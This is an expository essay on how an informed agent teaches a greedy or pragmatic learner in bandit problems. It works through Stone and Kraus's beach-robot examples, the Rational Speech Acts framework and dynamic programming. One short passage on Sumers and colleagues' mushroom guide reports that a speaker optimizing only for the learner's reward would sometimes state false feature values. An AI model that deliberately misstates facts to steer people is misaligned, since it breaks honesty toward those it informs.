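# How an informed agent communicates reward information to a learner in bandit problems

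## Bandit problems with one player who knows the rewards

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. Choosing, or "pulling", an arm yields a random reward from that arm's fixed distribution, and the player wants the largest possible total reward. The name comes from slot machines, which were nicknamed "one-armed bandits". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler in front of several machines that look identical but pay differently. The original application was the medical trial, where the arms are drugs and some patients may receive a worse drug while doctors learn which one works.

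The textbook bandit problem has one player, the learner. A smaller body of work adds an informed agent, who knows or at least sees the rewards and wants to maximize the same total reward as the learner. The informed agent can help the learner through its own choices, its answers to questions, or its messages.

### Learning alone

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use two arms to show why the single player's problem is hard. The first arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is the better arm, with an average reward of 3/4. A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest average reward observed so far. With probability 1/4, its first trial of the better arm gives 0. It then pulls the worse arm forever, because that arm's observed average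 stays at 1/2 while the better arm's stays at 0. The learner can also get stuck later, for example if the better arm gives a 1 followed by two 0s and its average falls to 1/3, so the probability of getting stuck is at least 1/4.

Regret measures the damage. It is the expected reward that the learner loses by not choosing the best arm every time. If μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, μ* the average of the best arm and T the number of rounds, then

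R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the arms the learner actually pulled. Over 100 rounds the stuck learner pulls the worse arm 99 times and loses 1/4 each time, a regret of 24.75 out of an attainable 75.

The remedy is to return occasionally to arms that look bad. This exploration competes with exploitation, which means pulling the arm that looks best so far. Good rules for balancing the two bring the average loss per round towards zero, but the total loss still grows. Foster and Rakhlin prove that for any rule there is some problem with A arms on which regret after T rounds reaches the order of √(AT), so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles the unavoidable loss. A player who knew each arm's average reward would have no regret, so the learner's regret is the most that an informed agent could save it.

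The greedy rule can fail because the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. Foster and Rakhlin point out that the rule would work well if the learner saw every arm's reward in every round. The learner can get some of this missing feedback by watching a second player's pulls.

### Arms with features

In the basic bandit problem, a result from one arm carries no information about the others. Real options usually have something in common, and the best one often depends on the circumstances. A contextual bandit allows for this. Before each choice, the learner observes a context, such as a patient's medical history, and must find a good rule for choosing an arm in each context.

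Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, use a version about foraging for mushrooms. There are nine kinds, one for each combination of three colours (green, red, blue) and three patterns (spotted, solid, striped). The context is a patch of three mushrooms, and the forager picks one. The value of a mushroom is the sum of the values of its features:

R(a, w) = w·φ(a).

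φ(a) is a list of six entries, one per feature, with a 1 where mushroom a has the feature and a 0 where it does not. The list w holds the value of each feature, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In their set-up, green is worth 2, blue −2, spots 1 and stripes −1, while red and solid are worth 0. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth 3, a spotted red mushroom 1 and a striped blue mushroom −3.

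The forager can see colours and patterns but does not know w. Because rewards are linear in the features, it can use what it learns about one mushroom to estimate the rewards of others. For example, the value of green affects the rewards of three of the nine kinds. For linear problems in general, Foster and Rakhlin give a learning rule with a regret bound that depends on the number of features, not the number of arms. Linear rewards also let an informed agent tell the learner about features as well as individual arms.

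### What the second player knows and can do

In *To Teach or not to Teach?* (Stone and Kraus, 2010), two robots collect cans from beaches. The older robot, the learner, chooses greedily between two beaches and can no longer be reprogrammed. The newer robot, the "teacher", knows the payoff distribution of every beach, including a third, better beach that the learner cannot reach. Sumers and colleagues' informed agent is a mushroom guide (the "speaker") who knows w and sees the forager's current patch, but not the patches the forager will visit later.

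*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a less informed agent, a human who starts out not knowing the rewards and learns them during play. In each round, the human asks for an arm and a robot chooses which arm to pull. The robot sees the human's requests but never the rewards. The human is therefore informed only relative to the robot, and has little useful information to communicate at first.

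The channels of communication also differ. The two beach robots have no common language, so the older one can learn from the newer one only by watching which beach it visits and how many cans it brings back. Sumers and colleagues list other routes for their forager, who might watch an expert demonstrate which mushrooms to pick, offer the expert two mushrooms and see which one they eat, or listen to what the expert says.

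How much reward the informed agent loses by communicating depends on the channel. A teaching pull is a pull of an arm other than the informed agent's best, made so that the learner sees the result, as when the new robot visits a poorer beach to show the old one what it yields. The agent loses the difference between the average rewards of the two arms. The mushroom guide loses no reward by speaking but may speak only once, so sending one message means giving up the chance to send a different one. Some models instead penalize each word, such as *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), which applies a constant penalty per word when a speaker helps a listener pick out the right image from a set.

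These problems also differ in whether the learner knows that it is being taught. The old beach robot does not, because its builders did not anticipate a second robot, so it treats the other robot's haul as more data. The forager may well know, and can then ask why the guide chose one remark over another. The robot in Chan and colleagues has to rely on a model of how the human chooses. If it assumes that the human already knows the best arm when the human is still learning, the pair can settle permanently on a worse one.

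All these models assume that the two players want the same thing. Stone and Kraus's informed agent maximises the sum of both robots' payoffs, and the mushroom guide wants the forager to eat well. When a human and a machine share the human's reward function but only the human knows it, the model is called an assistance game, also known by the older name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The learner in these models does not need to worry, as a shopper does with a seller, that the informed agent is pursuing its own gain at the learner's expense. But the informed agent may still say something false. Sumers and colleagues calculate that a guide who cares only about the forager's harvest will sometimes say that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, because the exaggeration steers the forager to better mushrooms.

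### Two meanings of "horizon"

The value of information depends on how many decisions are left to improve. This number is called the horizon, a term the literature uses in two ways.

Stone and Kraus define the horizon as the number of rounds left, where a round consists of one pull by the informed agent and then one by the learner. The informed agent decides afresh every round, so it can teach now, teach later, or teach twice. Sumers and colleagues define the horizon H as the number of choices the learner makes after hearing the guide's only message. The guide can see the patch where the learner makes its first choice, but it cannot foresee the patches for the other H − 1 choices. They interpret H as a measure of autonomy, with the learner closely supervised at H = 1 and increasingly on its own as H grows.

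So with a horizon of four, the informed agent has four more chances to teach in the beach problem but only one in the mushroom problem, where four choices depend on it.

### Literal learners, pragmatic learners and the plan between them

To choose a good message or pull, an informed agent has to predict how the learner will interpret it. A learner that knows this can infer the agent's reasons from its choice. The Rational Speech Acts framework, which *(RSA)^2* (2025) traces to work by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman in 2012, expresses this reasoning in three equations. It builds on the philosopher H. P. Grice's account of conversation, in which hearers work out what speakers mean by assuming that the speakers are trying to cooperate.

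Let w be the state of the world, which only the informed agent knows, and u the message. In the form that Sumers and colleagues give, the three steps are:

Literal learner: L₀(w | u) ∝ 𝓛(u, w)

Informed agent: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp[β·U(u, w)]

Pragmatic learner: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w)·P(w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one computes the right-hand side for every option and rescales until the probabilities add up to 1. In the first line 𝓛 acts as a dictionary. It gives 1 if message u is true in state w and 0 if it is false, so the literal learner rules out the states that contradict the message and stops there. (*A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) also multiplies this line by the prior P(w), the learner's belief before the message. With equal priors the two versions agree.)

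In the second line, the informed agent chooses a message based on its usefulness U. When β is near zero, it chooses almost at random, and when β is high, it almost always chooses the most useful message. In the standard framework, a message is more useful if it leads the literal learner to assign a higher probability to the true state, so U(u, w) = ln L₀(w | u). The third line is Bayes' rule. The pragmatic learner computes how likely the informed agent would have been to send this message in each possible state, and weights these probabilities by its prior.

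The usual example is the remark "I ate some of the cookies". Suppose there were three cookies and Bob knows Alice ate at least one. Taken literally, "some" is true whether she ate one, two or all three, so a literal Bob who hears it gives each case a probability of 1/3. "All" is true only if she ate three. If she did, "all" would leave a literal Bob certain of the truth and "some" would leave him at 1/3, so with β = 1 she says "all" with probability 3/4 and "some" with probability 1/4. If she ate one or two, only "some" is true, so she says it. A pragmatic Bob who hears "some" takes into account that Alice would probably have said "all" if she had eaten all three. He therefore weighs the three cases as 1, 1 and 1/4, and his probability that she ate all the cookies drops from 1/3 to 1/9. With β = 3, it drops to 1/57.

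Sumers and colleagues apply the chain to bandits by letting w stand for the feature values and changing U so that a useful message is one that raises the reward the learner later earns. Suppose the patch holds a spotted red mushroom, a solid red one and a striped blue one, and the guide tells the forager to take the spotted red. A literal learner takes it but learns nothing about the next patch. A pragmatic learner asks which feature values would have made this good advice. The two red mushrooms differ only in pattern, so spots are probably worth more than a solid cap, which will also help the learner choose among green and blue mushrooms.

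In the standard framework, as *(RSA)^2* notes, the pragmatic learner can never come to believe something that the literal meaning excludes, but with the reward-based U it can. For example, when Sumers and colleagues' pragmatic learner hears that spots are worth 1, it still finds it plausible that they are worth 2, because a guide who cares only about the harvest might well have deliberately misstated the number.

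In the equations, u can be a sentence, a pull or a demonstration. The beach problem uses only the first two links. The old robot takes every result at face value and the new robot plans around that, but no one works backwards from the plan.

*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) criticises the bottom of the chain, arguing that a speaker who plans for a purely literal hearer is a "naive speaker" and that it is unclear what useful part such a hearer could play in Grice's account. This objection has some force for conversation between people. It has much less where the learner is a machine with a fixed rule, like the old beach robot, because that machine really is a literal learner and planning for it as one is correct. The chain can also be extended upwards, with informed agents who plan for pragmatic learners and learners who allow for that. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different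 Pragmatic Levels* does so, and cites evidence that people can interpret messages at more than one level. However many levels are added, each player still needs a correct model of the other. If Bob is wrong about how Alice chooses her words, his inference from them will be wrong too.

### Earning and informing

The informed agent often has to choose between earning the most now and giving the learner the most information. Acting alone, the new beach robot would go to the best beach every day. With the old robot watching, that trip still brings in the most cans, but it teaches the old robot nothing useful because the old robot cannot get there. A trip to the better of the other two beaches brings in fewer cans but may correct a mistaken record. The mushroom guide faces the same conflict when choosing what to say. Naming the best mushroom in the patch secures this pick, but a literal learner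 must then guess wherever that mushroom does not grow. Saying what green is worth may help less with this pick and more with later ones. In Chan and colleagues' problem, a human whose way of choosing does badly in isolation can be the better partner, provided that each choice reveals the previous reward.

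## Teaching a greedy learner by pulling a worse arm

Stone and Kraus use the two beach robots to work out when an informed agent should give up reward to correct a learner's mistaken record. The new robot (the informed agent) and the old one (the learner) share a charging station, so they take turns, and the new robot goes first in each round.

The new beach, which only the informed agent can reach, is Arm*. The better of the two older beaches is Arm1 and the worse one is Arm2. Their average payoffs are ordered μ* > μ₁ > μ₂. The informed agent also knows how many rounds are left. The learner chooses greedily based on both robots' results, but first tries any arm that nobody has pulled yet.

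Earning and informing would not conflict if the old robot could also go to the new beach, because the most profitable trip would then show it which arm to use. They also would not conflict if the informed agent's own earnings did not count. In an earlier model by Brafman and Tennenholtz, which Stone and Kraus compare with theirs, the informed agent mainly tried to maximise how often the learner chose the right action, so it gave up nothing by teaching.

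Stone and Kraus call the pair an ad hoc team. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues pose the wider challenge of building an agent that can collaborate with teammates without planning a joint strategy beforehand. Rescuers might, for example, bring robots built by different groups to the same disaster site. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the field's key assumptions as no prior coordination, no control over the teammates, and teammates who cooperate. The old beach robot is an unusually easy teammate because the new robot's designers know exactly how its teammate chooses.

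### One round left

Suppose each robot has one pull left. The average payoffs are μ* = 10, μ₁ = 9 and μ₂ = 5. The robots have seen one result from each of the older beaches, 6 from Arm1 and 7 from Arm2, so the learner wrongly prefers Arm2.

If the informed agent pulls Arm*, it earns 10 on average and the learner goes to Arm2 for 5, a total of 15. If it pulls Arm1 instead, it earns 9 on average and the learner adds the new result, y, to its record. Arm1's observed average becomes (6 + y)/2, which is more than 7 if y is more than 8. Let η be the probability of that. The learner then switches to Arm1 and earns 9 with probability η, and otherwise stays with Arm2 and earns 5. The expected total from teaching is

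9 + 9η + 5(1 − η) = 14 + 4η.

This total is more than 15 when η is above 1/4, so the lesson would be worth giving even if it were much less reliable than Stone and Kraus assume. They assume that η is above 1/2, which puts the total above 16.

The same arithmetic gives a general rule for the last round. The teaching pull costs μ* − μ₁, and if it works, the learner gains μ₁ − μ₂. Teaching therefore pays when

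μ* − μ₁ < η(μ₁ − μ₂).

A disappointing result does no further harm, since the learner was going to pull Arm2 anyway. But teaching is worthwhile only if the learner's mistake would lose enough reward. If μ₂ were 8 instead of 5, the learner would gain only 1 by switching, and teaching could at best break even.

To use the rule, the informed agent has to work out η from the payoff distribution and the learner's record. This is simplest when each arm pays either 1 or 0. Let pᵢ be the probability that arm i pays 1, which is also its average payoff. Let nᵢ be the number of times either robot has pulled the arm and mᵢ the number of times it paid. When the learner prefers Arm2, teaching pays if two conditions both hold:

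(m₁ + 1)/(n₁ + 1) > m₂/n₂

p* − p₁ < p₁(p₁ − p₂)

The first condition is that one more success would raise Arm1's observed average above Arm2's. Otherwise no result can change the learner's choice, and the informed agent gives up reward without any benefit. The second condition is the general rule with η = p₁, because only a success will make the learner switch.

*Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013), the journal version of the work, gives an example where teaching is narrowly not worthwhile. The probabilities are p* = 0.5, p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.16, and the learner has seen Arm1 succeed once in three pulls and Arm2 twice in five. Another success would raise Arm1's average from 1/3 to 1/2, above Arm2's 2/5, so the first condition holds. But teaching lowers the informed agent's expected reward by 0.1 and raises the learner's by only 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096.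 The informed agent should therefore pull Arm*, for an expected total of 0.66 rather than 0.656.

The conditions are hard to meet when Arm1 rarely pays. The expected gain cannot exceed p₁², so if Arm1 pays one time in ten, teaching is worthwhile only if p* is below 0.11. A long record also makes the conditions harder to meet. If the learner had seen Arm1 pay ten times in thirty, its average would still be 1/3, but another success would raise it only to 11/31, or about 0.35. The learner would not switch because this is below 2/5.

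With Gaussian payoffs, which follow the bell curve, there is no largest possible result. Some result would always be high enough to make the learner switch, and the informed agent has to calculate how likely it is. To bring Arm1's average level with Arm2's, the teaching pull must yield

y = x̄₂(n₁ + 1) − x̄₁n₁,

where x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the observed averages. If Φ(y) is the probability that a pull of Arm1 yields less than y, teaching pays when

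1 − Φ(y) > (μ* − μ₁)/(μ₁ − μ₂).

In the opening example, y is 8 and the right-hand side is 1/4. If Arm1's payoffs have a standard deviation of 2, the probability that one exceeds 8 is about 0.69, and the expected total from teaching is about 16.8.

The learner's record and the true averages now enter the same inequality, so a tiny difference in the record can reverse the decision. Stone and Kraus show this with three arms that have averages of 10, 9 and 7 and equal standard deviations, where teaching is worthwhile only if its probability of success exceeds 1/2. The learner has seen 6.99 from Arm1 and 8 from Arm2, so Arm1 must yield more than 9.01 to overtake Arm2. That is slightly above Arm1's true average, so the probability falls just short of 1/2 and the informed agent should not teach. If the earlier result from Arm1 had been 7.01, the threshold would be 8.99 and the informed agent should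 teach.

### Pulls that never pay

The informed agent should never pull the arm that the learner is about to pull, whatever the payoff distributions and however many rounds remain. The learner will produce a result from that arm itself, and the informed agent can earn μ* in the meantime.

Barrett and Stone (2011), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork Modeled with Multi-armed Bandits*, a paper that extends the model to endless play with discounted rewards, prove this by comparing two plans. Suppose that three rounds remain and the learner is about to pull Arm1:

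| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early plan: informed agent | Arm1 | X | Y |
| Early plan: learner | a | b | c |
| Patient plan: informed agent | Arm* | Arm* | X |
| Patient plan: learner | Arm1 | a | b |

Under the early plan, the informed agent pulls Arm1, and the learner sees the result and pulls some arm a. Under the patient plan, the learner pulls Arm1 itself, sees the same result and then pulls a. After two rounds of the patient plan, the learner has the record it would have had after one round of the early plan. The informed agent can then copy the early plan one round late.

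Most pulls occur in both plans and cancel out. The patient plan has two extra pulls of Arm*, worth 2μ*. It lacks the early plan's last round, Y and c, which is worth at most μ* + μ₁ because the learner cannot reach Arm*, so the patient plan earns at least μ* − μ₁ more. The same calculation works for any larger number of rounds. With one round left there is nothing to copy, but Arm* still earns more than the arm the learner would have pulled next.

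The comparison treats each arm as having a queue of results, so its next result is the same no matter who pulls it or when. Stone and colleagues point out that the conclusion still holds if payoffs depend on timing, provided that the informed agent does not know how they depend on it.

The informed agent should also never pull Arm2, the worst arm. This is easy to see in the last round, when pulling Arm2 leads to a total of at most μ₂ + μ₁, while pulling Arm* leads to at least μ* + μ₂. If the learner is about to pull Arm2, the previous rule already forbids the agent from pulling it. The difficult case is when the learner narrowly prefers Arm1 and several rounds remain, because a poor result from Arm2 might keep the learner from switching to it later.

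Stone and Kraus show that even this is not worthwhile. Let S be the plan that starts with Arm2 and then continues optimally. In the alternative plan, T, the informed agent pulls Arm* and watches the learner. Each result the learner gets from Arm1 or Arm2 is the next in that arm's queue, so it would have come up in S as well. The informed agent can use these results to simulate S until S requires a result that the agent has not yet seen. For example, if the learner pulls Arm1 in the first round of T and Arm2 in the second, the two results are the same as those from one round of S in which the informed agent pulls Arm2 and the learner pulls Arm1.

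If the learner's records in T and the simulated S match when it is the informed agent's turn, the informed agent switches to S and follows it from there. T always reaches the match later than S, because in S the informed agent's first pull also used up a result from one of the learner's arms. The extra pulls in T are all of Arm* and replace the last few pulls of S. At least one of those replaced pulls is the learner's, so T gains at least μ* − μ₁.

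If the records never match, the informed agent pulls Arm* to the end. The simulation is then stuck because S requires a result from Arm2 that the learner has never produced. Once the shared results cancel, T has at least one more pull of Arm* than S, S has at least one more pull of Arm2, and T is ahead by at least μ* − μ₂. So the informed agent should never pull Arm2 just to lower the learner's estimate of it. It can teach usefully only by pulling Arm1 when the learner is about to choose Arm2.

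Stone and Kraus also state that the informed agent should not teach while either of the learner's arms is untried. This is correct if Arm1 is untried. If both arms are untried, the learner will pull each of them once in the next two rounds, and the informed agent can earn 2μ* while it waits. If only Arm1 is untried, the learner will pull it next.

But the claim is too strong when only Arm2 is untried. Suppose that two rounds remain, Arm* always pays 10 and Arm2 always pays 6. Arm1 pays 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, and its only pull so far gave 0. The learner will try Arm2 next whatever the informed agent does. One success would raise Arm1's average only to 5, but two would raise it to 6.67, above Arm2's 6. The informed agent therefore has to pull Arm1 in both rounds to change the learner's final pull. Starting with Arm1 gives an expected total of 32.53, against 32 for starting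 with Arm*. Barrett and Stone repeat the claim, although their argument rules out only the arms that the learner is about to explore. The algorithm in the journal version compares both options in these states too, so the overstatement does not affect its answers.

### Teaching with the second-best arm

Extra arms that only the informed agent can pull make no difference, since it would use only the best of them. When the learner has extra arms, the informed agent should still avoid pulling the learner's worst arm and the one the learner is about to pull, but any of the others may now be the right one to teach with.

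One reason is that the best arm's past results may be too low to offset in the time left. In an example adapted from Stone and colleagues, one round remains, μ* is 10, and the learner's three arms have true averages of 9.1, 9 and 5. Each has been pulled once, giving −100, 6 and 7 respectively, so the learner is about to choose the worst arm. To make it choose the best arm, the informed agent would need a result above 114 from that arm. A result above 8 from the second-best arm is enough to make the learner choose that one, which is almost as good.

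More surprisingly, a lesson about the second-best arm can pay even when the learner is about to pull the best one. Stone and colleagues give an example with two rounds left and arms that pay 1 or 0:

| | Probability of paying | Record | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm* | 0.101 | | |
| Arm1 | 0.1 | 1 in 3 | 0.333 |
| Arm2 | 0.095 | 1 in 4 | 0.25 |
| Arm3 | 0.0001 | 7 in 24 | 0.292 |

The learner will pull Arm1 next. With probability 0.9 that pull fails, and Arm1's average drops to 0.25. The learner would then turn to Arm3, which almost never succeeds. If the informed agent pulled Arm2 first and succeeded, this would be prevented, because Arm2's average would rise to 0.4. Even if the learner's next pull of Arm2 failed, the average would still be 0.333, above Arm3's. The paper calculates an expected total of 0.3215 if the informed agent starts with Arm2 and 0.3202 if it starts with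 Arm*. The learner's starting record is unlikely in this example, since an arm as bad as Arm3 would hardly ever succeed seven times in 24 pulls, but the paper gives another example in which the starting record is quite likely.

### How much depends on the learner

The one-round conditions require the informed agent to know how the learner will react to a new result. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed and known teammate may not seem very "ad hoc". They reply that a rescue team may know how each type of robot behaves without knowing which types will turn up, and that old machines often stay in use after no one can reprogram them.

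This is a good defence for old machines, but people are harder to predict. *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (2021) cites an experiment by Zhang and Yu in which a "knowledge gradient" rule described human play better than the other rules they tried. A player following this rule chooses each pull as if it must afterwards stay with whichever arm looks best. So it may pull an arm partly to learn about it, which a greedy learner never does with an arm it has already tried. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) found that people use different strategies, only some of which are close to greedy.

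Uncertainty about the learner makes teaching less attractive. In the example with averages of 10, 9 and 5, suppose the informed agent believes that the learner is greedy with probability q and otherwise pulls the same arm whatever it has just seen. The expected gain falls from 4η to 4qη, so teaching is worthwhile only if qη is above 1/4. If η = 1/2, q must be above 1/2.

Stone and Kraus test an ε-greedy learner, which chooses an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise acts greedily. With ε = 0.01, the totals hardly change. When η = 1/2, the total is 16 with teaching and 15.02 without it. Random choices reduce the expected gain to 4η(1 − ε), so at this η, teaching in the last round is worthwhile if the learner chooses at random less than half the time.

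The rules about which arms never to pull are more robust, because the copying arguments behind them work for any learner, greedy or not, whose choices depend only on the results it has seen. The arguments would fail for a pragmatic learner, which also considers who pulled the arm and why. Such a learner could reason that the new robot would never visit the worst beach, so whichever of the two older beaches it visits must be the better one. The learner would then switch to Arm1 however few cans the new robot brought back, and the total in the example would be 18.

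If the robots shared a language, the new robot could name Arm1 and go to Arm* itself, for a total of 19. The old robot cannot understand such a message, but many current systems could. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests language models that have to work together in ordinary language without an agreed protocol. For partners like these, what matters is how much reward is given up to send a message rather than to make a teaching pull.

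Most later work on ad hoc teamwork drops the assumption that the teammate is known. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes a dominant method in which developers train an agent with a varied population of partners so that it can cope with unfamiliar ones. According to *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), researchers have mainly tried to build agents that adapt to how their partners play. Stone and Kraus's informed agent also adapts to its partner, but does so to change what the partner believes about the arms.

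### Leading a teammate

The journal version also includes the full proof about the worst arm and pseudocode for choosing pulls over several rounds. Its largest addition is a related problem, which Stone and colleagues call leading. The two agents now act at the same time, and the team's payoff depends on the combination of their actions. In the simplest case, the teammate expects its partner to repeat its last action and chooses the best response to that. One of their examples has these payoffs:

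| | Teammate: b0 | Teammate: b1 | Teammate: b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: a0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader: a1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Leader: a2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair start at a0 and b0, earning 25, and would do best at a2 and b2, earning 40. If the leader jumps straight to a2, they earn 0 on that turn because the teammate is still playing b0, then 40 from the next turn on. If the leader goes through a1, they earn 10, then 33, then 40. Compared with earning 40 throughout, and counting the starting turn, the pair lose 55 by jumping and 52 by going through a1, so the gradual route is better even though it takes a turn longer.

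As in the bandit problem, the informed agent accepts a loss now to change what a simple teammate does next. But here the teammate is mistaken about its partner's next action rather than the average rewards of its own arms. The leader can reliably correct this mistake, whereas a teaching pull may give a bad result by chance. In 1,000 randomly generated three-by-three tables, Stone and colleagues found 44 with at least one starting point from which a gradual route was best. They also prove that if the teammate responds to several of the leader's past actions instead of only the last, finding the route with the smallest total loss is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

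## How the number of rounds left changes whether teaching pays

A teaching pull costs reward once, but a learner that has switched to a better arm can benefit in every later round. So one would expect teaching to pay more often when more rounds are left. Suppose that a lesson works with probability η, that its effect lasts, and that without it the learner would stay with Arm2 to the end. With r rounds left, teaching then pays when

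μ* − μ₁ < r·η(μ₁ − μ₂).

In the earlier example with success rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.16, teaching with one round left gives up 0.1 in expected reward for an expected gain of 0.096, so it is slightly worse than not teaching. With two rounds left, the expected gain doubles to 0.192, which exceeds the 0.1 given up.

Other work on greedy learners gives some support to the assumption that an untaught learner stays with the worse arm. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025), like Foster and Rakhlin's two-armed example, describes a greedy learner that gets permanently stuck on a worse arm. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that in a series of short-sighted agents, all but a few may choose the bad arm. When the arms are close, the paper's lower bound on the probability of failure falls with the inverse square root of the number of initial results, so four times as much data only halves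 the bound.

Whether the old beach robot can get stuck like this depends on whether Arm1's observed average is above or below Arm2's true average, μ₂. While the learner keeps pulling Arm2, Arm1's observed average doesn't change and Arm2's approaches μ₂. If Arm1's observed average is above μ₂, Arm2's will eventually fall below it, and the learner will return to Arm1 without help. If Arm1's is below μ₂, the learner may never return. In the example, Arm1 has succeeded once in three pulls, and 0.33 is well above Arm2's true 0.16. If Arm1 had succeeded only once in ten, the learner might stay with Arm2 permanently and lose 0.24 a round. With enough rounds left, some teaching would then raise the total reward.

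### Adding a second round

Arm2's record in the example is two successes in five pulls. With two rounds left, Stone and colleagues calculate an expected total of 1.3544 if the informed agent starts by teaching and 1.32 if it starts with Arm*. The second round makes teaching worthwhile, as expected. But the advantage is only 0.034, compared with the 0.092 implied by the simple inequality, because the effect of teaching may not last. If the teaching pull succeeds and the learner's own pull of Arm1 then fails, Arm1's record becomes two in five, the same as Arm2's. In the algorithm used to calculate these totals, the learner goes back to Arm2 when the arms are tied.

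The result depends on this treatment of ties. If the informed agent does not teach, the learner's pull of Arm2 fails with probability 0.84. A failure brings Arm2's record to 2 in 6, which ties with Arm1's 1 in 3, and the algorithm then keeps the learner on Arm2. If the learner instead chose at random between tied arms, not teaching would be better, with a total of about 1.42 against 1.38 for teaching.

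Gaussian payoffs provide cleaner evidence because ties almost never occur. In Stone and Kraus's example with averages of 10, 9 and 7, teaching is slightly worse than not teaching when one round is left. With two rounds left, a teaching pull in the first round still loses about 0.004 more than it gains in that round. But in their simulations, it raised the share of cases in which the learner entered the last round preferring Arm1 from 29.5% to 64%. The average total for the last round rose from 17.74 to 18.32, which far outweighs the first-round loss.

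### When an extra round makes teaching worse

An extra round also helps a learner that nobody teaches, because it has more time to discover its own mistake. In the example with success rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.16, a second failure would lower Arm2's record to 2 in 7, below Arm1's 1 in 3. With three rounds left, the learner can fail twice on Arm2 and still use Arm1 in the last round. It is then better to start by not teaching, with a total of 2.155 against 2.119. According to Stone and colleagues, this is still true with four rounds left, but teaching is better again from five rounds to sixteen, the most they report.

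Their main counterexample shows a switch from teaching to not teaching between one round and two. Arm* succeeds with probability 0.076075, Arm1 with 0.076 and Arm2 with 0.075. Arm1 has succeeded 3,020 times in 40,000 pulls and Arm2 910 times in 12,052. The learner very slightly prefers Arm2, and a single result can change that:

| | Arm1's average | Arm2's average | Learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
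| At the start | 0.0755000 | 0.0755061 | Arm2 |
| Teaching pull succeeds | 0.0755231 | 0.0755061 | Arm1 |
| Teaching pull fails | 0.0754981 | 0.0755061 | Arm2 |
| No teaching; learner's pull of Arm2 fails | 0.0755000 | 0.0754999 | Arm1 |
| Teaching pull fails, then learner's pull of Arm2 fails | 0.0754981 | 0.0754999 | Arm2 |

With one round left, teaching sacrifices 0.000075 in reward and gains 0.076 × 0.001 = 0.000076 on average, so it is the right choice by one millionth. The lesson will probably fail, but teaching is still worthwhile because it sacrifices so little reward.

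With two rounds left, not teaching gives a slightly higher expected total reward (0.303075) than teaching (0.302228), because the learner will probably correct itself. If the informed agent pulls Arm*, the learner pulls Arm2, which fails with probability 0.925, and a failure makes the learner switch to Arm1 for the last round. If the agent teaches by pulling Arm1, the learner switches immediately with a probability of only 0.076. Otherwise, the failed pull lowers Arm1's average just enough that the learner no longer switches after its own failure with Arm2.

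Stone and Kraus point out that the starting records are not particularly unlikely, since both observed averages are close to the true ones. But the wrong choice loses less than 0.3% of the total, and the arms are so similar that the learner's choice between them hardly matters.

The Gaussian counterexample has larger stakes. The best arm averages 2.025, Arm1 averages 2 and Arm2 averages 1. Arm1's payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, and Arm2's hardly vary. The learner has seen one result from each of these two arms, 3 from Arm1 and 3.4 from Arm2. With one round left, a teaching pull of Arm1 has a 3.6% chance of yielding the 3.8 needed to make the learner switch to Arm1. The switch would gain 1, so the expected gain from teaching is 0.036, which exceeds the 0.025 the teacher gives up by not pulling the best arm.

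With two rounds left, teaching is not worthwhile in this example. Without a lesson, the learner pulls Arm2, gets almost exactly 1, sees Arm2's average drop to 2.2 and switches to Arm1 for the last round. A teaching pull of Arm1 has a 27% chance of yielding less than 1.4, which would put Arm1's average below 2.2 and prevent that switch. This risk outweighs the lesson's expected gain of 0.011 in the first round. However, the example starts from a record that could not realistically arise, because Arm2 has a true average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.0001, so it would practically never yield 3.4.

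The three-round case above is a more ordinary example of the same effect. An arm that succeeds 16% of the time has about a 15% chance of succeeding exactly twice in five pulls, and the wrong choice loses nearly 2% of the total reward.

### Working backwards from the last round

Stone and Kraus use dynamic programming to find the best choice for any number of rounds. This method solves the last round first and uses its solution to solve earlier ones. When each arm's reward is 1 or 0, a state consists of five numbers: the successes and pulls of Arm1 (m₁ and n₁), those of Arm2 (m₂ and n₂), and the number of rounds left. The order of past results does not matter, because a greedy learner uses only the averages.

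The value of a state is the expected total that both agents will earn from there if the informed agent plays as well as possible. With no rounds left, every state has value 0. With one round left, the algorithm computes the expected totals for teaching and for pulling Arm*, then stores the better action and its value. With two rounds left, it adds the expected reward of the current round to the stored values of the states that might follow. For example, if the learner prefers Arm2 and the informed agent pulls Arm*, the value is

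p* + p₂·[1 + V(m₁, n₁, m₂ + 1, n₂ + 1)] + (1 − p₂)·V(m₁, n₁, m₂, n₂ + 1),

where V is the stored value with one round fewer. A teaching pull leads to more possible states, since its result changes Arm1's record and may also change which arm the learner pulls next. The algorithm continues until it reaches the actual starting state. It also keeps the best action for every later state, so the informed agent can look up its next move during play.

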